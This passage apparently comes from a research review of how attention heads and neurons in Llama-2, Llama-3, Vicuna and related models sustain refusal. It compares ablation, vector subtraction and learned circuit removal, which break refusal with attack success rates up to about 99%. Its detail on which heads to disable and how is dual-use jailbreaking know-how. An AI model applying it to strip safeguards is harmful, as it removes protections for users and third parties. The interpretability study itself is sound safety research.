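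Vicuna depends less on any fixed group of heads. It answered more harmful requests at baseline, around 27%, which left less room for an increase but cannot explain a gain of only 15 points. Vicuna and Llama-2's chat version share a base model but differ in their later training, so heavy reliance on one head may be particular to the chat version.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found a fixed set of heads in a different way, by looking for those that behave differently when a jailbreak succeeds. They compared harmless instructions, harmful requests that the model refused, and the same harmful requests inside successful jailbreak prompts. About 10,000 attempts yielded only 378 pairs of a refused request and its successful jailbreak for Llama-2 7B, and 176 for Llama-3 8B.

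The first step is to find which part of each head's output contributes to refusal. If a head's weighted average of values is v and its output matrix is W, the head writes Wv to the stream, and its contribution along the refusal direction is

(Wv) · r = v · (Wᵀr)

The vector Wᵀr therefore picks out the part of v that contributes to refusal. The toy head had a weighted value of 3.0 and an output matrix of (1, 0.5). Scaled to length one, r is (1, 0), so Wᵀr is 1 and the head's score is 3.0 × 1 = 3.0. The refusal direction comes from a middle layer, so for heads in earlier layers Yin and colleagues pass it back one layer at a time through the heads' output and value matrices. They leave out the MLP blocks and the rescaling between layers.

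Yin and colleagues then classify the heads by how much the distributions of these scores overlap between kinds of prompt, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions). A head qualifies if its scores on refused harmful requests and on harmless instructions overlap by less than 0.5. Some qualifying heads' scores also shift when the harmful request appears inside a successful jailbreak, again with an overlap below 0.5. The researchers call these heads adversarially compromised if the average score falls and safety-aligned if it rises.

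They analysed only the layers up to the one that supplied the refusal direction. Of the 416 heads in those layers of Llama-3 8B, they found 21 compromised heads, 17 safety-aligned heads and 80 that responded to harmful requests in much the same way with or without the jailbreak. In Llama-2 7B, the numbers were 20, 19 and 43 out of 480. Compromised heads were concentrated in the first four layers and safety-aligned heads in the middle ones.

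These counts depend heavily on the cutoff. In Llama-3, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves 7 compromised heads, and raising it to 0.6 gives 45.

To test whether the compromised heads matter, Yin and colleagues subtracted a vector from their outputs at the end of the instruction:

v ← v − 0.8 · Wᵀr

In the toy example, this intervention lowers a weighted value of 3.0 to 2.2, so the head still contributes to refusal. A head with a value of 0.2 would drop to −0.6 and start to work against refusal. Removing either head through zero ablation would instead set its value to 0. The experiment therefore measures how many heads must be altered in this way to steer the model away from refusing, which could be more or fewer than the number that would have to be removed for the same effect.

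When Yin and colleagues altered eight compromised heads, the attack success rate rose from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3 8B and 81.6% in Llama-2 7B. Altering all the compromised heads gave 99.5% and 83.7%. Altering the same number of randomly chosen heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%. General damage to the models is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the altered models' replies also stayed coherent in the examples the researchers inspected. They do not say how they judged whether an attack succeeded, so the comparison with random heads is more informative than the exact percentages.

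Applying the same subtraction to the safety-aligned heads during successful jailbreaks reduced the average strength of refusal-related activations in the middle layers by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. This supports the idea that these heads help maintain a signal of harmfulness during an attack, but it does not show that the model needs them to refuse an ordinary harmful request.

### Larger models may need more heads

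After identifying 62 compromised heads among the 1,728 they analysed, Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3 70B with 50 harmful requests. They found that eight heads had almost no effect.

| Compromised heads altered | Attack success rate in Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 6% |
| 8 | about 7% |
| 20 | about 76% |
| 40 | about 97% |
| 62 | about 98% |

A rate of about 95% required 40 of the larger model's 5,120 heads and 8 of the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,024, or 0.8% in both cases. The share of heads may therefore be a better measure of concentration than the count. But the match could be a coincidence, since it rests on only two models. Yin and colleagues also call the larger model's results preliminary, and they had only 40 successful jailbreak pairs from which to identify its heads.

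The steep rise between 8 and 20 heads resembles a threshold. If the model refuses whenever the combined signal from many heads is strong enough, weakening a few heads changes little until the signal falls below the required level. Refusal would then look more robust in an experiment that stopped at eight heads than in one that continued to 20.

### Whole heads compared with smaller units

Yu, Fu and colleagues (*SafeSeek*, 2026) searched for a safety circuit, a set of components that together sustain refusal, and allowed it to include MLP neurons as well as attention heads. They trained an on-off switch for each component and optimised all the switches together, rather than scoring components one by one.

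Each switch depends on a number z, which a sigmoid function converts to a value between 0 and 1. The component stays if that value is above 0.5 and is removed otherwise. For example, a z of 0.4 gives 0.60, so the component stays. Gradient descent can't train a hard switch directly, because a small change in z usually has no effect. Yu and colleagues therefore run the model with the hard on-off values but adjust z as if the switch were smooth, a technique called the straight-through estimator. The training objective rewards stopping the model from refusing harmful requests, preserving its other abilities, and removing as few components as possible. They trained the switches on 100 examples.

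The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge. The last column is for AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks that they did not use to find the circuit.

| Units removed | Share of heads | Share of neurons | Attack success rate | Rate on AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| Heads and MLP neurons | 3.03% | 0.79% | 96.9% | 81.5% |
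| Heads only | 8.89% | none | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| Neurons only | none | 0.32% | 96.1% | 96.6% |

Removing heads and neurons in Qwen3-8B had a similar effect, raising the attack success rate from 0.3% to 99.2%. The high rates on AgentHarm suggest that the circuits are not specific to the requests used to find them.

The search reached only 60% after removing about 91 whole heads from Llama-3.1, but reached 96% after removing far smaller shares of neurons. This suggests that whole heads are a coarse unit for locating refusal in this model. A head may contain some parts that support refusal and others that the model uses for other things, and removing the head removes both. The result does not show that MLP blocks alone sustain refusal, because Yu and colleagues define a neuron as a single output of a weight matrix, which can include parts of an attention layer.

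The 91 heads that Yu and colleagues removed are hard to reconcile with the three that Zhou and colleagues needed, but the experiments differ in several ways. The models are different, and Yu and colleagues switched off the heads' outputs, an intervention that had little effect on Zhou and colleagues' fixed groups. Yu and colleagues' search also had to preserve other abilities, and it used gradient descent, which does not guarantee the smallest possible set. A smaller group might therefore work as well or better.

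Yu and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, removing everything except a small safety circuit. The circuit contained 0.32% of the heads (about three) and 1.38% of the neurons, and the attack success rate was 0%. They conclude that this circuit is sufficient for refusal. The 0% is weak evidence for that, since a model stripped of nearly all its parts would also get 0% if it wrote nonsense. A stronger test would check that the circuit refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones.

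### How small is a small set?

The studies disable heads in different ways and for different purposes, so their counts are not competing estimates of a single quantity.

| Study and model | Heads affected | Choice of heads | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Llama-2 7B | 1 (0.1%) | new for each request | uniform attention | 64% attack success |
| Zhou and colleagues, Llama-2 7B | 3 (0.3%) | fixed | uniform attention | 72% attack success |
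| Yin and colleagues, Llama-3 8B | 8 (0.8%) | fixed | subtraction of a vector | 95% attack success |
| Yin and colleagues, Llama-3 70B | about 40 (0.8%) | fixed | subtraction of a vector | about 97% attack success |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama-3 8B | 50 (5%) | new for each request | zero ablation | harmful answer in a published example |
| Yu and colleagues, Llama-3.1 8B | about 31 (3%), plus 0.79% of neurons | fixed | outputs switched off | 97% attack success |

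Zhou and colleagues use a small set to mean one to three heads whose loss of selective attention breaks refusal in a particular model. Yin and colleagues use it to mean enough early heads to steer the model away from refusing. Huang and colleagues report 50 heads as one point on a curve and do not present that number as the minimum.

These figures don't measure how many heads take part in refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever a signal exceeds 5, and ten heads each contribute 0.6, for a total of 6. Disabling any one head leaves 5.4, so the model still refuses and every head looks unimportant when tested alone. Disabling any two leaves 4.8, and the model stops refusing. A researcher could then report that refusal depends on two heads, although all ten contribute equally.

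Zhou and colleagues tested all 1,024 heads one at a time, so this problem could affect their result. The test is good evidence that a few heads in Llama-2 matter a great deal on their own, but weaker evidence that the others do nothing. The random-head controls in Yin and colleagues' experiments have a similar limitation. They make it unlikely that just any eight heads would have the same effect, but a random draw from hundreds of heads would usually miss most of a larger pool of contributors.

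The size of the set also affects any comparison with few-shot heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, a random set of three would share 0.06 heads on average with Yin and Steinhardt's group of about 20 function-vector heads, and a random set of 50 would share about one. A single shared head would therefore be notable only for the set of three. Finding no shared heads would mean little for that set, because other heads that contribute to refusal could still be among the 20.

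## Why do different studies name different safety heads?

Three research groups have together named seven attention heads in Llama-2-7b-chat as important for whether the model refuses, and no head appears in more than one study. The groups rank heads by different scores, which may capture different stages of refusal. Two of them also disabled heads, by different methods, while the third only measured each head's output. These differences could produce separate lists even if all three groups were studying the same process.

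Zhou and colleagues disabled each of the model's 1,024 heads in turn and found that head 2.26 mattered most for safety. Huang and colleagues ranked heads by their projection onto the refusal direction and found four that came near the top for all 50 of their harmful requests. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for heads whose output favours the first word of a refusal or of a helpful answer.

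| Study | Named heads | Part of the 32-layer network | What gives a head a high rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 2.26 | early | refusal weakens when the head attends uniformly |
| Huang and colleagues | 12.0, 12.1, 16.0, 16.30 | middle | large output along the refusal direction |
| He and colleagues | 21.14 | late | output favours "Sorry" over "Sure" on harmful requests |
| He and colleagues | 26.4 | late | output favours "Sure" over "Sorry" on harmless requests |

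These heads are the top entries in longer rankings, which may overlap further down. A fourth method, activation patching, copies a head's output from a run on a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one. In this model, the heads that did most to induce refusal this way were in layers 5 to 10, which contain none of the seven. Patching tests whether a head's output is enough to cause refusal, while ablation tests whether the model needs that output to refuse.

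The late position of 21.14 and 26.4 follows partly from how He and colleagues score heads:

score = O · u(Sorry) − O · u(Sure)

O is what the head writes at the last token, and u(t) is the vector that the model uses to turn the final residual stream into a logit for token t. Suppose u(Sorry) is (0.5, 0.2) and u(Sure) is (0.1, 0.4). The toy head, which wrote (3.0, 1.5), adds 1.8 to the logit for "Sorry" and 0.9 to the logit for "Sure", so its score is 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9.

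This method, direct logit attribution, ignores any effect a head has through later layers. An early head could supply the signal that later layers turn into "Sorry" and still score close to zero. He and colleagues found little direct contribution before about layer 20, as expected from such a score. They also translated the output of head 21.14 into words and got "sorry" on harmful requests but greetings such as "Hello" on harmless ones. This is good evidence of what the head outputs, but they did not remove the head to see whether the model would still refuse.

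### Uniform attention compared with output scaling

Zhou and colleagues compared uniform attention, which lets a head keep writing to the residual stream, with output scaling, which shrinks the value matrix until the head writes almost nothing. The table shows the rise in attack success rate, in percentage points, averaged over groups of one to five heads.

| Model and choice of heads | Malicious Instruct: uniform attention | Malicious Instruct: output scaling | JailbreakBench: uniform attention | JailbreakBench: output scaling |
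|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, same heads for every request | 68 | 2 | 63 | 0 |
| Llama-2, new heads for each request | 46 | 22 | 50 | 30 |
| Vicuna, same heads for every request | 11 | 13 | 33 | 8 |
| Vicuna, new heads for each request | 20 | 15 | 33 | 10 |

In Llama-2, the effect of ablating a fixed group of heads depends almost entirely on the ablation method. The method also changes which heads look important. Zhou and colleagues ranked the heads using each of two methods and found minimal overlap between the top-10 lists. The list from uniform-attention ablation was more stable across sets of requests.

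Output scaling had only a weak effect on refusal, but probably not because the intervention was too gentle. It reduced Llama-2's accuracy on ordinary zero-shot tasks more than uniform attention did.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads work by picking out crucial information from the prompt, and that uniform attention prevents this. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why removing a head's output entirely does less harm than making its attention uniform. One possible reason is that a head under uniform attention still produces output, which can be misleading.

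Suppose a request has six tokens, and a head's value is 5 at the one harmful word and −2 at each of the others. With 90% of its attention on the harmful word, the head adds 4.3 along the refusal direction. Other components contribute 2.0, and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 1.5.

- Intact, the total is 6.3 and the model refuses.
- With the head's output set to zero, the total is 2.0 and the model still refuses.
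- Under uniform attention, the head writes −0.83, the total falls to 1.17 and the model answers.

In this invented case, the model can refuse without the head, but a corrupted version of the head can stop it from refusing. The large effect of disabling head 2.26 could be of this kind. If so, the uniform attention result would show only that interfering with a head can break refusal, not that refusal depends on it.

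Each ablation also produces its own ranking of heads, so the two columns for a collection may describe different heads as well as different interventions. Applying both ablations to head 2.26 alone would separate the two effects.

The contrast between the two ablations is also much weaker outside the fixed groups in Llama-2. When Zhou and colleagues chose three new heads for each request, output scaling raised Llama-2's attack success rate by 32 points on Malicious Instruct and 41 on JailbreakBench, while uniform attention raised it by 33 and 39. In Vicuna, the two ablations had similar effects on Malicious Instruct even with fixed groups. So what a head adds to the stream does matter in some cases.

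### Removing the heads that read the system prompt

Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, found that they could remove 20 supposed safety heads with almost no effect on refusal. They ranked heads by how much attention each one pays to the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) while the model writes its reply:

SAS(h) = (1/|O|) Σᵢ Σⱼ aₕ(i → j)

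SAS stands for Safety Attention Score. The first sum runs over the |O| reply tokens and the second over the system prompt's tokens. The term aₕ(i → j) is head h's attention from token i to token j. In a two-token reply, a head that puts 0.7 of its attention on the system prompt at the first token and 0.5 at the second scores 0.6.

Srivastava and Panda tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 50 harmful requests each. With all heads active, the models refused 39, 49 and 50 requests respectively. The researchers then set the outputs of the 5, 10, 15 or 20 highest-scoring heads to zero. At every level, one refusal turned into compliance in Mistral, one in Llama-3 and none in Gemma. Zeroing 20 other heads chosen at random changed nothing. With samples this small, the true rate of refusals turning into compliance could be around 10%, but that is still far below the effect of disabling head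 2.26 in Llama-2.

In Mistral and Llama-3, misdirecting attention weakened refusal far more than removing heads did. Srivastava and Panda conclude that refusal lies in routing (where the heads draw information from) rather than in what they add to the residual stream. The rest of the model still carries enough of the safety signal when a head is missing, but a misdirected head keeps adding information from the wrong tokens, and later layers cannot detect the error.

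The results for fixed groups in Llama-2 fit this reading, since uniform attention also disturbs routing while the head still writes its output. But Srivastava and Panda's comparison is uneven because they removed at most 20 heads, while the misdirection was not confined to those 20. Zeroing was also the only ablation they tried. Applying uniform attention to the same 20 heads would have been a more direct test.

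A simpler explanation is that the score picks out heads that attend to any system prompt, whatever the request. A head that attends equally to 100 tokens, 60 of them in the system prompt, would score 0.60, slightly more than the highest-scoring head in Llama-3 (0.591). Srivastava and Panda computed the score only on harmful requests, so these scores can't be used to tell whether a head behaves differently on harmless ones. Nine of the top 20 heads in Llama-3 are in layer 0, where no earlier layer has combined information across tokens, so they are unlikely to be responding to the harmfulness of a whole request.

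Some of these heads may still contribute to safety by carrying the system prompt's instructions. Zhou and colleagues gave two base models, which had no safety training, a prompt with safety instructions and a few sample answers, and the models refused nearly all harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues attribute the refusals to in-context learning, and they leave out system prompts when searching for safety heads to avoid selecting heads that serve in-context learning. A chat model that lost its system-prompt heads could still refuse as it learned to in training.

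### Could self-repair hide a head's role?

Self-repair is a third possible explanation of the null result. The 20 heads may normally contribute to refusal, but other components may compensate when they are removed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect on ordinary text in Pythia-1B by comparing two quantities. One is the head's direct effect, the amount it adds to the score of the right next token. The other is how far that score changes when they replace the head's output with its output on a different text:

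self-repair = change in score + direct effect

If a head directly adds 2.0 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, other components have made up the remaining 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed this self-repair, but the score usually still dropped slightly.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) traced self-repair in GPT-2 on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. Removing three heads that copy the name made backup heads attend to it more. Two other heads, which normally lower the name's score, attended to the name less and so lowered its score less. These two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair, so much of the apparent compensation was reduced suppression of the name.

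*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether "repair" is the right word. On the same kind of task, it finds that the opposing heads are already coupled to the heads they oppose in the intact model. It also treats ablation as a dose, which differs between zero and mean ablation of the same component. How much a model seems to compensate may therefore depend partly on the value that replaces the head's output.

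Self-repair could account for some of Srivastava and Panda's null result, and their measure would not detect it. They recorded only whether each reply was a refusal, so a model could become much less inclined to refuse without changing the number of refusals. However, if repair is imperfect, the damage should become easier to see as more heads are removed, and the number of refusals stayed the same as the number of heads removed rose from 5 to 20. The evidence for self-repair in Pythia-1B also concerns mainly later layers, while many of the heads removed from Llama-3 were in layer 0.

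Self-repair also does not generally prevent zeroing from affecting refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) looked for heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models. Zeroing the top 3% brought the share of harmful replies below 10%, even though the paper lists self-repair as a limit on ablation. Huang and colleagues obtained a harmful answer from Llama-3 8B, one of the models that Srivastava and Panda tested, by zeroing 50 heads chosen by projection. They removed more heads than Srivastava and Panda did, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the ranking matters as well as the ablation.

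The null result is probably due mainly to the choice of score. The score counts attention to the system prompt, but a head can attend to the prompt without contributing to refusal, and removing such heads would have little effect with or without self-repair. The routing explanation remains possible, but Zhou and colleagues' results support it better than this experiment does. To decide between the explanations, researchers could compute the same attention score on harmless requests, then apply uniform attention to the top heads and measure small changes in the probability of refusing.

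### Recognising harm and producing a refusal

A model has to detect that a request is harmful and then produce a refusal, and different components may do these two things. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares the residual stream at two positions. At the last token of the instruction, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful. At the template tokens that follow, they cluster by whether the model refuses. The two groupings do not always match, as when a model refuses a harmless request.

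Steering provides causal evidence for the distinction. The paper uses a "reply inversion" task, which has the model judge whether a request is harmful and separates the form of its answer from its usual tendency to refuse. Pushing activations along a harmfulness direction and along a refusal direction had opposite effects on the answers. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) adapts the task to single heads by scaling a head's activations and checking whether the model's judgement reverses. This separates heads that encode harmfulness from heads that help carry out the refusal.

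Attention and MLP blocks may divide the work in a similar way. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) finds that early attention makes harmful and harmless prompts easier to tell apart, while MLP blocks write the evidence for refusal into the residual stream. Harmfulness is already detectable in base models, but the MLP blocks in chat versions write refusal more strongly and more specifically for harmful prompts.

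Zhou and colleagues found similar evidence when they put the base model's attention weights into the chat version of Llama-2 and left everything else unchanged. The combined model refused almost as reliably as the original chat model. Much of the effect of safety training therefore seems to come from changes outside the attention weights, although disabling an attention head can still disrupt refusal.

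The seven named heads could then belong to successive stages. Head 2.26 may help detect harmful content, the heads in layers 12 and 16 may carry the resulting signal, and head 21.14 may turn it into an apology. This fits the heads' positions and what each score measures, but it is only a hypothesis. A simple test would be to apply uniform attention to head 2.26 and check whether the later heads contribute less to refusal.

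The heads that Huang and colleagues found may not be specific to harm. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions the model cannot answer, such as questions about invented people. They built 213 matched sets of prompts, each with an answerable version of both kinds of request, and computed one refusal direction for each kind. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models (1 would mean identical directions). A head with a large projection onto a refusal direction may therefore help the model decline for any reason. Ablating such heads and testing both kinds of refusal would show whether they do.

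### Prompt templates and judges

The prompt format affects both how often a model refuses and which heads can contribute. When *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* left out the template tokens after the instruction, refusal of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2 7B, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B, and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 8B. Heads that act at these tokens would be hard to find in a study that leaves the tokens out.

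Zhou and colleagues found head 2.26 using a plain format, but they also tested Llama-2 with its official template and a one-line system prompt. In that setup, the intact model answered none of the harmful requests. When they made the safety head's attention uniform, the model answered more than 30%, about half the 64% they found in the plain format. The format therefore changes the size of the effect but doesn't account for all of it.

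The way each study judged replies cannot explain why the named heads differ, because all three groups can rank heads without judging any replies. It can affect whether an ablation seems to work. Srivastava and Panda searched replies for refusal phrases, and they acknowledge that this may count too many replies as refusals. They could therefore have missed a successful ablation if the model complied but included a warning. Zhou and colleagues lengthened their own phrase list after reading the ablated models' replies, because the models' style had changed. Huang and colleagues used a model as the judge, which does not depend on such phrases.

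### Which findings hold across methods?

The best-supported finding is that interfering with a small, well-chosen share of heads weakens refusal in Llama-2 and Llama-3. Zhou and colleagues did this by making the heads' attention uniform, Huang and colleagues by zero ablation, and Yin and colleagues by subtracting part of each head's output. The result holds whether refusal is measured with a phrase list or judged by a model, and in Llama-2 it also holds with the official template.

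Related models also tend to share safety heads. Zhou and colleagues found substantial overlap between the top heads of Llama-2 and Vicuna under both ablations. He and colleagues, using direct logit attribution, found the main refusal and affirmation heads in the same positions in the two models, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. Both studies compare the same two families, which share base models, so they provide little evidence about unrelated models such as Qwen or Gemma.

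The importance of any particular head is much less certain. Zhou and colleagues tested all 1,024 heads, including 12.0 and 21.14, and under uniform attention neither mattered as much as 2.26. They could still matter. For example, 12.0 and 12.1 could each compensate for the loss of the other. But of the seven heads, only for 2.26 is there direct evidence that disabling it alone, for every request, makes Llama-2 answer most of the harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

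## Are the safety heads also induction or function-vector heads?

No published study appears to have tested this overlap directly, though someone may have done so in a thesis or code repository. A direct test would score every head in one model for refusal, induction and function vectors, then count the refusal heads that also score high on either of the other two. Papers on refusal heads have mostly used different prompts, scores and models from papers on few-shot heads.

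The evidence is indirect and differs by head. Head 2.26, which matters most to refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat under uniform attention, is probably not a function-vector head, but it could support few-shot learning in another way. The middle-layer heads that Huang and colleagues selected by their projection onto the refusal direction are better candidates for overlap.

Researchers have compared attention heads across other functions. Yang and colleagues scored the same heads for symbolic induction, ordinary induction and function vectors. Son and colleagues plotted each head's contribution to refusing unsafe requests against its contribution to refusing unanswerable ones. In all three models they plotted, most heads lay near zero on both axes. Replacing one of those axes with the function-vector score would give the missing comparison between refusal and function-vector heads.

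### How many shared heads would chance produce?

Take a model with 1,024 heads, 20 of them on a few-shot list and 10 on a safety list. If the two lists had nothing to do with each other, the probability that they share exactly k heads would be

P(k) = C(20, k) · C(1004, 10 − k) / C(1024, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average number of shared heads is 10 × 20 / 1,024, or about 0.2. The table also covers a longer safety list, and a case in which both lists draw only on the same ten layers.

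| Heads that could be on the lists | Safety heads | Average shared | At least one shared | Two or more shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 1,024 | 10 | 0.2 | 18% | 1.5% |
| all 1,024 | 50 | 1.0 | 64% | 25% |
| 320, in ten layers | 10 | 0.6 | 48% | 12% |

One shared head is therefore weak evidence of a connection even when the safety list has only 10 heads, though two would be fairly surprising. With 50 safety heads, four shared heads would be about as surprising, since four or more would be shared by chance 1.4% of the time.

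These figures assume a single comparison. Because safety rankings disagree, a researcher might try several, and each one makes a coincidental overlap more likely. With five independent safety lists of 10 heads each, there would be a 63% chance that at least one shares a head with the few-shot list. The researcher should therefore choose the rankings and cutoffs before looking at the overlap.

A short list of safety heads can also show no overlap even when there is a real connection. Suppose one in five safety heads were also a function-vector head, about ten times the rate expected by chance. A list of three safety heads would still show no overlap 51% of the time, and a list of 10 would show none 11% of the time.

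Cutoffs also discard information. Yin and Steinhardt's induction and function-vector lists share few or no heads, yet heads on one list usually rank high on the other score. Todd and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-J, where three of the ten strongest function-vector heads (8.1, 12.10 and 24.6) also put between 31% and 56% of their attention where an induction head would. Reporting where each safety head ranks on the few-shot scores would be more informative than counting how many fall in the top 20. A correlation across all heads is less useful. Yin and Steinhardt avoided relying on one because the many heads that score low on both measures would dominate the result.

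### Matching heads for layer and output size

The third row of the table shows that if safety heads and few-shot heads both tend to be in the same ten layers, the chance of two shared heads rises from 1.5% to 12%, even with no connection between the two functions. Many kinds of head cluster at particular depths, perhaps because they need information that earlier layers compute. A fair test therefore compares how often safety heads are on the few-shot list with how often other heads from the same layers are.

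Ablation experiments need the same control. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) zeroes the most induction-like heads in each layer and compares the damage with that from zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer. In a supplementary check, Yin and Steinhardt instead drew their random heads mainly from one layer at a time to see how much the baseline depends on depth.

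Matching controls by layer becomes impossible when the group of heads is too large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a group of 443 heads in Pythia-2.8B that includes more than half the heads in 17 layers, leaving too few others in those layers to serve as controls. The controls it did use had sizeable effects of their own, removing 20.3% and 23.9% of the benefit the model gets from repeated text. Safety lists of 10 or even 50 heads should not have this problem in Llama-2, unless most of the heads are in one or two layers.

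Removing random heads can also affect the results. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a list of 500 random words followed by one word from the list, and measured the probability the models gave to the word that had followed it in the list. Removing 100 random heads raised this probability in every model except the base version of Gemma. One explanation they consider is that some of those heads normally compete with induction. They also excluded the 300 heads with the highest induction scores from the random draw, which makes the contrast with induction heads sharper than a fully random draw would.

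A head could also make both lists just because it writes unusually large vectors. If the toy head that wrote (3.0, 1.5) wrote (6.0, 3.0) instead, its projection onto the refusal direction would double. Its function-vector score would probably grow too, because replacing a larger output changes the model's prediction more.

One way to control for this is to pair each safety head with other heads from its layer whose outputs have a similar average length. Drawing thousands of these matched sets shows how often one shares as many heads with the few-shot list as the real safety heads do.

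Another option is to use a score that ignores size. *From Concepts to Components* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2025) ranks heads by the cosine similarity between a head's output and a vector for the concept of interest. The toy head's output has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with a refusal direction of (1, 0), and doubling the output doesn't change this. But a head that writes (0.03, 0) scores 1, although it adds almost nothing to the stream. A cosine ranking can therefore promote heads too weak to matter, so researchers need to check it with an ablation. But they could use the same formula for both a refusal direction and a function vector, which is an advantage here.

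### Where the heads are in Llama-2-7B

The Llama-2-7B family is best for comparing the heads because researchers have studied both kinds in it. In Todd and colleagues' heat map of its function-vector scores, the strongest heads are mainly in the middle layers, and all 20 heads on their list come before layer 20. Induction heads tend to be in slightly earlier layers.

Of the seven named safety heads, the four from Huang and colleagues (12.0, 12.1, 16.0 and 16.30) are in the middle layers, where most function-vector heads are. Heads 21.14 and 26.4, which He and colleagues found by direct logit attribution, are too deep to be on Todd and colleagues' list. Head 2.26 is far from the middle layers, but its depth alone does not rule it out.

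Similar depth is weak evidence of overlap. If Huang and colleagues' four heads were drawn at random from the 640 in the first 20 layers, the chance that at least one was among the 20 function-vector heads would be about 12%. Even if all 20 function-vector heads were in the same ten layers as those four, the chance would be only 23%. Induction heads and function-vector heads are also often in neighbouring layers, yet in most models the two lists share no heads.

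The exact head numbers would settle the question for these four, but the heat map does not label individual heads. Ye and colleagues compared their own heads with Todd and colleagues' list, so it should also be possible to check the safety heads against that list.

The result would still be uncertain near the cutoff. In Todd and colleagues' measurements, even the strongest head in Llama 2 7B raised the probability of the right answer by only about 0.047, and Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector scores in this model were very low compared with those in most other models they tested. The 20th head may therefore be hard to distinguish by score from the 30th, and a different set of tasks could change which of them makes the list.

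Both few-shot lists also come from the base version of Llama 2, while the safety lists come from the chat version. Evidence from other models suggests that this mismatch is tolerable. Bajaj and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four models and found similar average induction scores, such as 0.34 and 0.31 in Llama-3.1-8B. But an average can hide changes in individual heads, and some heads in the later layers of Gemma-2-9B did change noticeably. Su and colleagues found that the heads for four concepts in Gemma-2-2B, including "dog" and "French", were in the same places before and after instruction tuning, though none of these concepts involved refusal or few-shot learning.

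Other refusal heads appear in layers where function-vector heads are rare. The heads that Yin and colleagues called adversarially compromised were concentrated in the first four layers of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) examines a model that can answer with or without written reasoning, looking for heads that attend strongly to the empty reasoning section when the prompt is harmful. The most influential of these were also in the lower layers, and removing them lowered an internal measure of refusal more than removing random heads did. If early heads like these support few-shot learning, they probably do so by supplying information to function-vector heads rather than by acting as function-vector heads themselves.

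### Did the safety heads exist before safety training?

Two of Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that they did. One is that the top safety heads of Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna, which share a base model but were trained differently afterward, overlap substantially. That much overlap among 1,024 heads would be unlikely if each training run had built its safety heads from scratch.

Llama-2-7b-chat still refuses almost as reliably when the base model's attention weights replace its own. The base model's heads must therefore already extract whatever information the chat model's other components need to refuse.

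A base model learns to predict text and receives no training in refusing requests, so these heads must have been useful for something else. They could therefore overlap with few-shot heads, but they could also have had many other functions. For instance, recognising that a passage concerns violence or crime helps to predict what comes next, as does recognising a request. Base models also see examples of people declining requests, so part of the refusal mechanism could come from ordinary text.

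*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* offers some evidence that safety heads recognise harm. It sets the contribution of selected safety heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat to zero and asks the model whether requests are harmful. The detection rate on AdvBench fell to 51.5%, and strengthening the heads raised it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the selected heads seemed to govern the refusal itself. But 51.5% is close to guessing on a question with two possible answers, so the ablation may have impaired Llama's ability to do the task and not just its recognition of harm. The same heads could be needed to follow any unusual instruction.

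The argument from shared heads also has weaknesses. The ranking uses no harmless requests for comparison, so the heads on both models' lists could be ones needed to read any text. Zhou and colleagues also did not report disabling head 2.26 in the experiment with the base model's attention weights, which would have shown whether the base version of that head has the same function.

A further test could connect safety heads to in-context learning more directly by disabling head 2.26 in the base version of Llama 2. Base models refuse nearly all harmful requests when the prompt contains safety instructions and sample answers, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to in-context learning. If disabling the head stopped these refusals, it would be needed both for refusal that comes from the prompt and for refusal that comes from training. If the refusals continued, the two kinds of refusal would depend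 on at least partly different heads.

### What the heads read and what they write

Function-vector heads affect the model through their outputs, whereas Zhou and colleagues' fixed groups of safety heads in Llama-2 seem to affect refusal through where they attend. Making these safety heads attend uniformly broke refusal, but shrinking their outputs almost to nothing did not.

This difference is evidence against the simplest version of overlap, in which a single head output carries information to later layers about both the task shown in the examples and whether to refuse. If that were so, shrinking the outputs should have weakened refusal.

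The two sets of heads could still overlap. A function-vector head also needs to attend to the right tokens, mainly the answers in the examples, so uniform attention would probably damage it too. Few-shot learning might need a head's output even if refusal does not. A misdirected version of that output could still disrupt refusal. Such a head would be on both lists, but removing it would impair only few-shot learning. Comparing the lists without an ablation would then overstate how much the two behaviours depend on each other.

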